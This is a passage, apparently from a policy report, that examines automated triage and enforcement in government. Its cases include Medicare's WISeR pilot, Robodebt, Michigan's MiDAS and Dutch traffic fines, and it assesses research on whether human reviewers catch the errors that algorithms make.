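CMS pays the company a share of the estimated saving when it turns down a request and the decision stands, but nothing for an approval. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* starts from average Medicare spending on the service in that region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. When the company denies a claim after treatment, the calculation starts instead from what Medicare would have paid.

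CMS has several safeguards against needless refusals. It audits the reviewing company's decisions, cuts payments for inaccurate ones and takes back the payment if an appeal succeeds. Doctors may resubmit a request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician. The company bears the cost of each resubmission and gets at most one payment per patient for a given service.

These safeguards work only if someone challenges or audits the refusal. If a doctor gives up and no auditor selects the case, the company keeps its payment for a wrong refusal. Thresholds based on the company's costs could therefore be very different from those based on the public's, and CMS has to correct the difference through audits and penalties.

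Early evidence shows that doctors are providing fewer of the selected services. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch, in research covered by HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). In the first six months, epidural injections fell by 15.0% from their earlier level, and the other selected services by 19.5%. Services that needed no authorisation showed no significant change, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, so the programme is the likely cause. Neprash said the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

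The approval rates are also hard to interpret. In Texas, 62% of requests passed at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to Washington Post figures cited in Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Physicians approved more than half of the requests that had not passed at first. These early figures from a single state don't show whether the first stage was properly cautious and the physicians did what the design intended, or whether it stopped many good requests and made patients wait unnecessarily.

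Patients have waited for care. CBS News reports that a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher spent ten hours on the road for one injection because he learned only on his first trip that he needed approval. A hospital association survey, published by Senator Cantwell's office, found that procedures in Washington state took four to eight weeks instead of about two. The survey calls for some caution, because hospitals earn money from these procedures and the senator wants to repeal the programme. But HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that CMS itself ordered Virtix Health, the company in Washington, to submit a plan for correcting missed deadlines. According to TechTarget, released records show that CMS sent queries or demands for such plans to at least four of the six companies in the first three months.

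In a letter from Representative DelBene's office (2026), members of Congress ask for better data, including the number of approved, refused and dismissed requests in each state, waiting times and appeal rates. In May 2026, Congress's audit office concluded that WISeR counts as a rule, in an opinion reprinted in the Congressional Record (2026). That finding gives opponents a faster procedure for trying to repeal it.

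### The dispute over Universal Credit reviews

Agencies can also use triage to choose which existing claims to check. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that selects claims for review in Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The department says staff will decide every case the model selects, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

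The dispute is about how often reviews find errors. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says only 21% of reviews identify a payment error. If so, about four in five people reviewed go through an intrusive check even though their payments are correct. The DWP says the reviews have saved £1.7 billion. Both figures can be right, because correcting a few large errors can save more money than many fruitless reviews cost. Both describe the existing review programme, so neither shows whether the new model selects cases better.

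A rate of 21% is far above the 2% at which a €40 review became worthwhile in the example, but the example left out the claimant's stress and lost time. If these were valued at €360 a review, the total cost would be €400 and the threshold 20%, so the reviews would barely be worth doing. How much the present selection helps also depends on how often reviewers would find errors in claims chosen at random. If they found them in 20% of claims, the selection would add almost nothing, but at 5% it would make their work about four times as productive.

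The Lab also says earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK, and it fears a model trained on historical data could repeat such bias. Outsiders would find this hard to check because the DWP keeps some of the new model's criteria confidential. The department's most senior official, Sarah Healey, said existing equality standards apply to the trial and the department would consider alternatives if the model performed badly.

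### How triage can confirm itself

Historical data can mislead even when every recorded decision is correct, because an agency finds ineligible applicants mainly by reviewing cases, and triage determines which cases it reviews. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* models this by providing human feedback only for the cases that the software has deferred.

Suppose two nationalities each have 1,000 visa applicants, and 10% of each group are ineligible. Officers have examined 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and they recognise every ineligible applicant they examine. The records will show 80 refusals for the first nationality and 20 for the second. A model trained on those records will rate the first group as four times as risky and send its members to officers again. The officers will refuse more people from that group than from the second, and the prediction will look accurate even though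 the groups are equally eligible.

From 2015, the UK Home Office used a visa streaming tool that rated applications red, amber or green, partly by nationality. Red applications received more scrutiny. In a legal challenge, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the campaign group Foxglove argued that past refusals led to more red ratings, which led to more refusals. A red rating could also make an officer more suspicious of an ordinary file. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020 without accepting the allegations, so no court ruled on the argument.

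Canada's ban on automatic refusals reduces the harm from biased past decisions but doesn't eliminate it. If officers were once unduly strict with some group, rules learned from their decisions will give that group fewer automatic approvals, and more of its members will face a full review. IRCC also has a tool that looks for risk patterns in cases of confirmed misuse, but officers can confirm misuse only in files they have checked.

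Exemptions create a similar blind spot. Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026) announces a one-year exemption for providers with at least 80% of their requests approved. During the exemption, the company doesn't review these providers' requests, so it is unlikely to notice if their standards fall.

An agency can test for self-confirmation by taking a random sample of automatic approvals and having officials assess them from the beginning, without knowing what the software decided. In the example of the two nationalities, a random sample from each group would show that about 10% of both were ineligible, and the apparent difference in risk would disappear. Tax offices can check the returns that a risk-management system has cleared in the same way.

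The sample has to be fairly large. In the worked example, the software approves 60,000 applications with an expected error rate of 1%. If officials review 300 of these and find three ineligible applicants, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%, so the agency wouldn't know whether the rate was below the 2% threshold. If they review 3,000 and find 30, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.4%. The larger sample costs €120,000, which adds about 4% to the €2.8 million that reviews and errors already cost.

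Random review can't reveal a bias that the reviewers share with the software. An agency could have two officials review some files separately and see how often they disagree, but this would also miss any bias the two share. Sampling also means checking people whose files contain nothing suspicious. That seems fair enough when an official can reread a file without contacting anyone, but harder to justify when a claimant has to produce months of bank statements.

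## Automatic enforcement: from detection to penalty

People who apply for a visa or a benefit start their own case, and they usually notice when nothing happens. In enforcement the agency starts the case, and the person may first learn of it from a demand for money. If nobody replies, the system treats the silence as acceptance and moves on to collection. An official usually considers the person's side only after an objection, so it is up to the accused to make their case an exception to the automated process.

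Dutch traffic fines and German payment orders have worked on this principle for more than thirty years. Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan relied on it too, and both ended in refunds and class actions.

### A speeding fine, from camera to bailiff

*Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften* (De Wilde and Nauta, 2025) describes the six steps a Dutch traffic fine can pass through. It is the first full evaluation of the 1990 act behind these fines.

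1. A camera detects the breach, for example a car doing 55 km/h where the limit is 50. About 75% of fines begin with automatic detection.
2. The number plate leads to a person through the vehicle register. That person is the registered keeper, who may not have been driving.
3. The Central Judicial Collection Agency (CJIB) sends a notice stating the time, place, offence and amount. It encloses no evidence, but the keeper can look at the camera's photograph online.
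4. The keeper has until a deadline to pay or to appeal to the public prosecutor.
5. If the keeper does neither, the first missed deadline adds 50% to the fine and the second doubles the new total.
6. CJIB can then take the money from the keeper's bank account or send a bailiff. If that fails, the authorities can take away the driving licence or the vehicle and, in exceptional cases, detain someone who is able to pay but refuses.

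A keeper who does not respond may never have read the letter. If the letter comes back undelivered, CJIB sends a second one to the address in the population register. If that also comes back, the keeper still counts as informed.

Dutch speeding fines are a standard example of automated enforcement, but CJIB officers still check every camera photograph themselves before they impose a fine. Software then sets the standard amount. The officers also check images from a newer type of camera that catches drivers holding a phone. With millions of photographs a year, each check can hardly take long, but the photograph normally contains what the officer needs to decide.

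CJIB's *Overtredingen 2025 Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften (Wahv)* (2026) records 7,570,861 fines for 2025, down from 7,913,692 in 2024. Fines for holding a phone rose by half, from 165,408 to 248,020. Officers stopped the driver in only 7.8% of the year's fines, and the other 6,981,580 were issued by number plate. The share of stops was similar in the first four months of 2026, at 8.3% of about 2.6 million fines, according to Security Management's *Meer verkeersovertredingen geconstateerd voor gevaarlijk rijgedrag*.

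### Fining the number plate

This volume required more than cameras. Before 1990, a Dutch traffic offence was a criminal matter, and the authorities could only offer the suspect a settlement. Many suspects ignored the offer, and the prosecutor then had to summon them to a hearing, which needed a judge, a prosecutor and a clerk. The keeper of a photographed car received a reply card for naming the driver, who would then get their own settlement offer.

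The 1990 act moved minor offences into administrative law. The authorities now impose a fine, which stands unless someone appeals. They don't have to investigate whether the driver was to blame, and they charge everyone the same amount for the same offence. Most importantly, they can fine the registered keeper if they don't know who was driving, which is the hardest fact to establish from a photograph. In most cases, they no longer need to establish it. This is another case of a legislature rewriting a rule into a form that software can apply.

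A car's keeper can be fined for an offence someone else committed while driving it. In one case, a man was fined because the person he had lent his car to failed to give way to a pedestrian at a crossing. The two had since fallen out, so he couldn't get the money back. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the fine in 2004, partly because he could appeal and partly because offences caught on camera would otherwise go unpunished.

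The act lists only three grounds on which the prosecutor must cancel a keeper's fine: somebody used the vehicle against the keeper's will, a business had rented it out for no more than three months, or the keeper had already disposed of it. A signed statement from the real driver is not enough. The appeal court also rejected the defence of an owner who had rented out the car through SnappCar, a car-sharing platform, because it did not regard this as a commercial rental. Parliament had limited the rental exception to businesses in 1997. An interviewee told De Wilde and Nauta that one keeper had repeatedly produced forged leases naming a fictitious renter abroad.

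In 2023, people appealed just over 6% of fines to the prosecutor, and a third of those appeals succeeded. Fewer than 1% of fines reached a judge, who hears the case only after the person has deposited security for the fine. Security Management's *Aantal verkeersboetes in 2024 met half miljoen gedaald* gives 8,463,917 fines for 2023, so the prosecutor's office must have received about half a million appeals.

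The act has achieved its own aims. It relieved the police and the courts, and CJIB eventually collects 93% of the fines. But for years it also left people who did not respond with enormous debts. Some of the worst came from register checks, in which the vehicle authority RDW compares its list of vehicles with the insurance records every day. If someone had scrapped a car or kept a dismantled moped in a shed without reporting it, the RDW imposed a new fine every three months for that single omission, and each fine added its own surcharges. Some of these people ended up in detention.

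The RDW now sends warnings first and issues fines for an uninsured vehicle only twice a year. Its staff also contact people who have received several fines in a row. CJIB offers payment plans from €75. The agencies have in effect put people back into a process designed to run without them, mostly at the collection stage.

The surcharges remain, and can still raise an average fine of €112.82 to €338.46. The average fine was only €75.57 in 2019. In *Verkeersboetes en oplopende betalingsproblemen* (2026), CJIB, which collects the fines, asks for lower surcharge percentages. Since June 2025 it has been able to waive surcharges in cases of hardship. By the end of February 2026 it had received about 760 requests, of which it had granted nearly 390 and refused about 160, according to the minister's letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The success rate is high, but very few people have applied.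 A planned trial of free payment reminders (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) could reach many more people, because nobody would have to request one.

### Payment orders that nobody examines

German courts automated a process that requires even less evidence. A creditor can apply for a payment order (*Mahnbescheid*) over an unpaid bill instead of suing. According to the European e-Justice Portal, the court does not check whether the debtor owes the money. Software can do most of the work because it only has to check whether the application is complete and plausible.

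The debtor has two weeks from the day the order arrives to pay or object, according to FIM-Portal's *Mahn- und Vollstreckungsbescheid*. The debtor needn't give reasons, and a late objection still counts until the court issues an enforcement order. If the debtor neither pays nor objects, the creditor can get an enforcement order and send in a bailiff. If the debtor objects, the creditor has to drop the claim or argue it before an ordinary court.

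The local court in Stuttgart introduced the automated procedure on 1 October 1982, and the other German states followed. Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024) reports that Stuttgart has since completed about 30 million procedures and issued more than 20 million enforcement orders. On average, 42 days pass between the application and the enforcement order. Scanners read up to 70 barcoded applications a minute, while a clerk needs about seven minutes to type in one paper form.

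Baden-Württemberg handled about 337,000 applications in 2023. Companies, lawyers and debt collectors filed 307,000 of them, private individuals only 15,000, and public bodies the rest. So the speed mostly benefits organisations that claim money routinely, while the person who receives the payment order may be dealing with one for the first time.

Objections to payment orders do reach the courts. Payment orders preceded 26,689 of the civil cases that Bavarian courts completed in 2024, or 24.2% of the total, according to statistics published by Verkündungsplattform Bayern. In about three-quarters of these cases there had been no enforcement order, which suggests that the debtor had objected in time. The figures show that debtors can get their case before a judge, but not how many should have objected and didn't.

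Even this very standardised procedure has cases that take up staff time. The Bavarian audit office, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, found that applications had fallen and software was handling a growing share of them from start to finish, yet staffing was well above its 2004 level. In 2022, each employee working on payment orders with a foreign element had an average of only 1.27 new cases a day. The auditors regard this as a staffing problem, and it may be one, but international cases are also among the exceptions in Dutch and Austrian family benefits.

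### How many notices are wrong

People can easily mistake a low objection rate for accuracy. Suppose an agency runs 1,000,000 automatic checks, and 2% of the people checked have broken a rule. The software detects 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the people who broke no rule.

The software finds 18,000 of the 20,000 breaches and raises 9,800 false alarms among the other 980,000 people. The agency therefore sends 27,800 notices, and 35% of them are wrong, even though the software is correct in more than 98% of all checks. There are so many false alarms because there are 49 innocent people for every guilty one.

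Now suppose that one in ten of the wrongly accused objects, as do 2% of those rightly accused, and that officials decide every objection correctly. The same system then yields three very different rates:

- 35% of all notices are wrong (9,800 of 27,800).
- 3.5% of all notices are withdrawn after an objection (980 of 27,800).
- 73% of objections succeed (980 of 1,340).

The agency's records contain the second and third rates but not the first. A minister defending the system can quote the 3.5% and a critic the 73%, but finding the true rate requires examining uncontested notices.

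Keepers appealed just over 6% of the Dutch fines, and a third of those fines were cancelled, which gives a visible error rate of about 2%. The appeal figures alone cannot establish the true rate, because they do not show what share of wrongly fined keepers appealed. If one in ten did, the true rate would be 20%, and if half did, it would be 4%. The photographs and the manual check make a figure near 20% implausible. Some appeals also succeed on other grounds, such as a failure to give the person a hearing.

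If only 0.5% of the people checked in the example had broken the rule, 69% of the notices would be wrong, even if the software worked just as well. An agency that extends its checks from the most suspicious files to everyone should therefore expect a larger share of its notices to be wrong. With the original figures, if officials examined all 27,800 cases before sending the notices, and caught nine in ten false alarms without dropping any real breach, only 980 wrong notices would go out, about 5% of the total. This review would cover less than 3% of the million people checked.

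### Robodebt and the averaged year

Australia made the first of these changes and removed the manual check at the same time. People on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the Department of Human Services compared these reports with tax data. The department used to manually review about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file for relevant information, according to an overview of the Royal Commission's report reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023).

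From 2015 a largely automated scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, took over the task. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software spread a person's income for the tax year evenly over the fortnights. If the average for a fortnight was higher than the income the person had reported, the department inferred that they had under-reported. It invited them to rebut this and demanded repayment if they did not.

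Averaging can make accurate reports look false. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the next 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income. Averaging gives her A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights in the year, so the software finds A$13,000 of undeclared earnings in the 13 fortnights she was on benefits.

Robodebt's income averaging works only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and they are unlikely to move on and off benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method also worked badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

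The department could now open far more cases than compliance officers could ever have managed. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government counts 220,439 reviews before 2017, 681,292 under the version that began early that year, and 247,459 under the one that began in October 2018. The total is about 1.15 million reviews, or about 230,000 a year from 2015 to 2019, more than eleven times the old annual number.

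Replying was hard. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people might have to find payslips from jobs they had left five years earlier. Some recipients could not reply because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Markers on vulnerable people's files should have excluded them or got them more help, but staff applied the markers inconsistently, and they often lapsed. The Robodebt Royal Commission later recommended that no such marker expire automatically.

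People who did not respond could lose their tax refunds or be contacted by debt collectors. The New Daily's *Call for debt collectors to pay up as Robodebt fallout grows* (2023) reports that three collection companies earned A$11.6 million for pursuing nearly 300,000 debts, although they recovered little more than ten cents in the dollar.

The published totals count different groups. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, in a 2026 opinion article, report A$1.7 billion in claimed debts and 433,000 people pursued. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. The New Daily (2023) counts only those who paid, reporting that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or almost A$2,000 each.

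Objections could have stopped the scheme early. Community Legal Centres Australia points out that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases, but the department kept using it for everyone else.

Outside supervision also failed. After widespread public criticism, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme and concluded in April 2017 that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that Serena Wilson, a senior official in the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled that investigation. It also found that Mark Withnell, a manager in the Department of Human Services, misled other officials who were preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015. The Commission classed both officials' actions as serious corrupt conduct but did not refer either person for prosecution, because key admissions are not admissible in a criminal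 court. It cleared the four other people it investigated.

The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the method did not comply with the law. According to the Robodebt Royal Commission's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero. The report, published in July 2023, found that the method was flawed from the outset, broke the rules on calculating income and was often inaccurate. It also found that the proposal put to cabinet mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacles to it. The failure was therefore due partly to the software's design and partly to people who knew about the problem and kept it from those who could have stopped it.

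### MiDAS and its different error rates

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software decide whether people had committed fraud. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and reopened cases from as far back as 2007, according to Government Technology.

The penalty was four times the sum in question, so someone accused of wrongly claiming $1,000 could owe $5,000 in total. Wanda Stokes, the head of the agency's parent agency, told the Associated Press (2017) that the agency couldn't lower this rate on its own because it was fixed in law. The state could also take the money from wages and tax refunds. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify accused people properly,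 so they could not appeal in time.

Writers often say simply that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, for example, applies the figure to all of its flags. In fact several error rates are in circulation, and each covers a different set of cases:

- The 93% comes from a state review of 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone. Reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The system had flagged 53,633 cases in total.
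- In about 28,000 other cases, staff had been involved to some degree. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, as stated in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).
- A separate figure of 92%, from the state auditor, concerns only findings that people appealed.
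- A text filed as testimony with the Maryland General Assembly gives 85% for 40,195 cases decided by algorithm alone, which may reflect a fuller count.

The first two reviews together cover 36,881 cases, and the agency or its reviewers reversed 75% of them. That is probably the fairest single figure for the whole system at that date, and it is still disastrous. A reversal means the person had not committed fraud, though some of these people may have received too much money through an honest mistake.

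The reviews are unusually valuable because they included people who had never objected. They also showed that the agency had averaged quarterly wages in 72% of the reversals among cases with staff involvement. Robodebt made the same kind of mistake with annual income.

The agency stopped issuing fraud findings made by computer alone in August 2015. A class action begun that year ended in a $20 million settlement for people whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. They waited almost nine years for it, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The school says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, and the settlement covers only some of them.

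### Evidence, objections and the burden of proof

The four systems all send demands automatically and act on silence, but otherwise they have little in common.

| System | Evidence behind the demand | How to object | Cost of staying silent | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch traffic fines | Usually a measurement or photograph, checked by an officer | Appeal to the prosecutor, free of charge | The fine can triple | The keeper must show that an exception applies |
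| German payment orders | The creditor's claim | Object within two weeks, without reasons | An enforceable debt | The creditor must prove the claim in court |
| Robodebt | Yearly income, averaged | Supply evidence of earnings from years before | Repayment, debt collectors, lost tax refunds | The recipient must disprove the debt |
| MiDAS | Computer matching, often with averaged quarterly wages | Appeal, often after inadequate notice | Repayment plus a 400% penalty | The claimant must overturn a finding of fraud |

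Germany's system demands the least evidence, but it is tolerable because objecting takes little effort and leaves the creditor to prove the claim. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh argue that AI systems reverse the burden of proof by making citizens prove their innocence. Robodebt did this, but the German rules show that automation doesn't require it. Those rules do little for someone who never opens the letter. No one has examined the merits of most of Stuttgart's 20 million enforcement orders, so their error rate is unknown, and the system's long life doesn't prove that the rate is low.

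The Dutch system puts the burden on the keeper. This is acceptable in most cases because the evidence is good and the sum is fairly small, with an average speeding fine of €79.99. Robodebt and MiDAS combined weak evidence with a heavy burden and large sums. Four cases are too few to show which of these faults mattered most, but MiDAS had all of them, and its penalties also multiplied the effect of each mistake.

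Money may also make an agency less interested in finding its own errors. Robodebt was a budget measure, and the Ford School lists raising revenue among Michigan's reasons for introducing MiDAS. De Wilde and Nauta report that Dutch governments have repeatedly raised traffic fines to close budget gaps, and that they rejected parliament's call for lower fines because of the cost.

Michigan's figures suggest that adding an official to the process helps. Findings with some staff involvement were wrong about half as often as those the computer made alone, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But 47.5% of the findings with staff involvement were still reversed, which is far too many. An officer at CJIB can see the phone in the driver's hand, but Michigan's staff couldn't tell from an average wage for the quarter what someone had earned in a particular week, so they had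 to go and ask if they wanted to check a finding.

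## What reaches the human reviewer

When software handles the easy cases, officials have less work, but the work that remains is harder. They may also spend more of their time checking the software's output, which people often do badly.

### The work that remains

Suppose an agency handles 1,000,000 cases a year. Officials need 5 minutes for each of the 900,000 easy cases and 60 minutes for each of the 100,000 hard ones. The easy cases take 75,000 hours and the hard ones 100,000. If software takes over every easy case, it handles 90% of the caseload, but officials' working time falls by only 43%. The average case that reaches an official now takes an hour instead of 10.5 minutes.

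This matters most in budgeting. If the agency cut its staff hours by 90% to match the automated share, officials would have 17,500 hours for 100,000 hard cases, or 10.5 minutes each. That might look normal to a manager because it equals the old average, but each of these cases needs an hour.

*AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025), a report on US state and local agencies, cites interviews with public administrators which indicate that chatbots shorten phone calls overall and leave staff with the more specialised cases. Shorey expects this to make the job more stressful. Callers often reach an official only after a chatbot has failed them, so they are already annoyed when the conversation starts.

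### Losing practice

Engineers faced this problem in process plants long before benefit offices did. Machines ran normal operation, and people took over when something went wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who want to eliminate the unreliable operator still leave that person every task they can't work out how to automate. The operator can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, chosen with little thought about how anyone will manage them.

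The operator also gets worse at these tasks. Physical skills decline without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need. They build up that knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Yet an operator takes over when the plant is behaving strangely, and then needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills.

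Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to a public agency. In the example above, an official who works 1,600 hours a year used to handle about 9,100 cases, of which about 900 were hard. After automation, the official handles 1,600 hard cases and so gets more practice with them. But officials lose the routine work that showed them what an ordinary file looks like and that new recruits could learn from. The argument applies more directly to someone who approves a machine's output all day and rarely has to step in, and to very rare exceptions, such as the Dutch child benefit claims for unusual vocational courses.

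Little evidence from public agencies supports the argument that officials lose skill when their work is automated. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, still cites Bainbridge's paper on industrial plants for this point. Shorey retells a case from Indiana, where online forms and a central call centre replaced interviews with experienced caseworkers. The new employees received complex calls they were too inexperienced to judge, and refusals rose by 50%. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left. But Indiana lost skill because it moved the work to new people, not because officials forgot how to do it.

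Nevada is developing an AI tool that drafts decisions on unemployment appeals for a person to approve. One official called it "somewhat of a training tool as well" because it finds laws that staff may not have known. This may create a subtler version of the problem, since a reviewer who learns the law from the tool will struggle to notice when the tool gets it wrong.

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. An agency could do the same by giving officials some routine files to decide from scratch. In the example, deciding 2% of the easy cases this way would take 1,500 hours and add 1.5% to the remaining workload. The same files could serve as the random sample for testing whether triage works, so the practice would add almost no work beyond that test.

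### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, others require officials to keep their discretion, and the most demanding require "meaningful" oversight. Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably do what any of these policies requires.

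Part of the reason is automation bias. Reviewers may fail to act because the system raised no alert, or follow its advice even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. Training and explicit instructions to verify the output don't eliminate the problem. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. Explanations of how the software reached its result sometimes increase people's trust in wrong advice.

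Reviewers also reject good advice. US judges often overrule algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, and Green reports that these overrides tend to be harmful. So the trouble is that people are poor at telling which outputs are wrong, not simply that they defer too much.

Green's conclusion about human review seems too strong for some settings, and later research is more mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they were better at using information the algorithm didn't have. The sample was only 62 judges, so this finding is suggestive at best.

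Experiments have begun to show what kind of help makes people rely too much on a machine. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with an AI assistant. The analysis covered only claims on which the assistant had limited confidence, which resemble the cases that triage sends to an official. When people saw only search results and the evidence the assistant had gathered, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the assistant had judged correctly and did not change on those it had judged wrongly. Some other forms of help raised accuracy more when the assistant was right but lowered it when the assistant was wrong, and overall accuracy didn't improve.

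*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for 122 low-confidence items. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on items the AI got right. On items it got wrong, people's accuracy was 19.3% without help and 24.6% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper interprets the gap between these two gains as a sign of over-reliance, but the help did no measurable harm, and people did poorly on the second group even when working alone. Human reviewers may often fail on the same cases as the AI, in which case an agency gains little by passing them on.

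Reliance can also grow with time. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, summarises his own experiments, in which people relied more on systems that gave direct answers than on those that supported deliberation. When the systems later gave bad guidance, people who had come to rely on them missed even obvious errors. This opinion article gives no figures, so it can't show how large the effect is, but it suggests that reviewers could look more alert in a short trial of a new tool than they will be a year later.

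### Child protection in Colorado

One of the first randomised trials of an algorithm in a working social service found that people did better with it. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, studied a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Every weekday morning, teams of about five social workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They have only minutes for each report and investigate about 30% of them.

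For a randomly chosen group of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. The estimates ranged from less than 0.5% for the lowest score to 48% for the highest. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not include the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Teams did not have to consult or follow the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

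The trial followed 4,681 children and used hospital records to measure harm, since many cases of abuse are never otherwise detected. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit into an index, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had access to the score (p just under 0.05). Admissions with injuries fell by 21%, or about 0.03 per child, though the evidence for that fall is a little weaker (p = 0.068).

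The teams did this without investigating more families overall. They also didn't investigate high-scoring children any more often, so they can't have been following the score mechanically. Their discussion notes suggest that, with the family's history already summarised, they paid more attention to what the score left out, such as recent changes in the family.

The score may also have corrected a bias in the teams. Black children with below-average risk scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children at similar risk when teams did not have the score, but the rates were comparable when they did. Only about 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

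Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone. They couldn't test this directly because legal and practical obstacles ruled out letting the algorithm make the decisions. The trial found no clear effect on later reports of abuse or on removals from home, although it was too small to detect even fairly large changes in removals.

I think the design explains much of the success.

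The social workers had information that the algorithm lacked, since they knew what the caller had just alleged, and the decision remained theirs. Michigan's staff, by contrast, often checked the computer's fraud findings against the same averaged wages that had produced them.

### Telling a review from a signature

The policies in Green's survey that require meaningful oversight don't define it. An outsider can still learn a good deal about the oversight from how long reviewers spend on a case, what they can see, whether they can change the result and how often they do.

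The time reviewers have for each case is the easiest thing to measure. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a US court can give the other side a default judgment. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, staff must first check more than a dozen legal requirements, in files that average about 55 pages. They handle up to 30,000 such requests a year in debt cases and spend about four minutes on each, according to Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. In a random sample of 92 requests from companies that buy up old debts, the court had granted every one, including six with defects that should have ruled out a judgment altogether.

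Trained law students needed 14.1 minutes to check a case properly. At that pace, checking 30,000 cases a year would take about 7,050 hours instead of 2,000. The difference is about three full-time jobs, though agencies sometimes call full review unaffordable. Without it, the court may be issuing more than a thousand wrong judgments a year in debt cases.

Worledge and colleagues then tested whether AI could help. They gave 66 law students a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. They also randomly assigned some students an AI assistant that made a recommendation on each requirement and cited the relevant lines in the file. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few that unaided students had avoided.

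Students without AI rejected 73% of the cases with the most serious defects, compared with 82% for students with the assistant, while the court had rejected none of its six such cases. The numbers are small, and students in an experiment may be unusually careful, but more time and a checklist may have helped more than the AI did.

Extra time is of little use to a reviewer without evidence. A reviewer who sees only the machine's conclusion can check whether it looks plausible, but not whether it is true. With good evidence, such as a Dutch traffic photograph, the reviewer can properly check the conclusion even in a quick review.

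Authority is harder to judge from the outside, because a reviewer may have the right to overrule the software but little chance to do so in practice. Colorado's caseworkers could get around incorrect benefit rules only by entering fictitious data. Spatola points out that deferring to the machine can be rational where managers set productivity targets. Legal experts cited by Shorey fear that Nevada's reviewers will feel pressure to work as fast as the tool that drafts their decisions.

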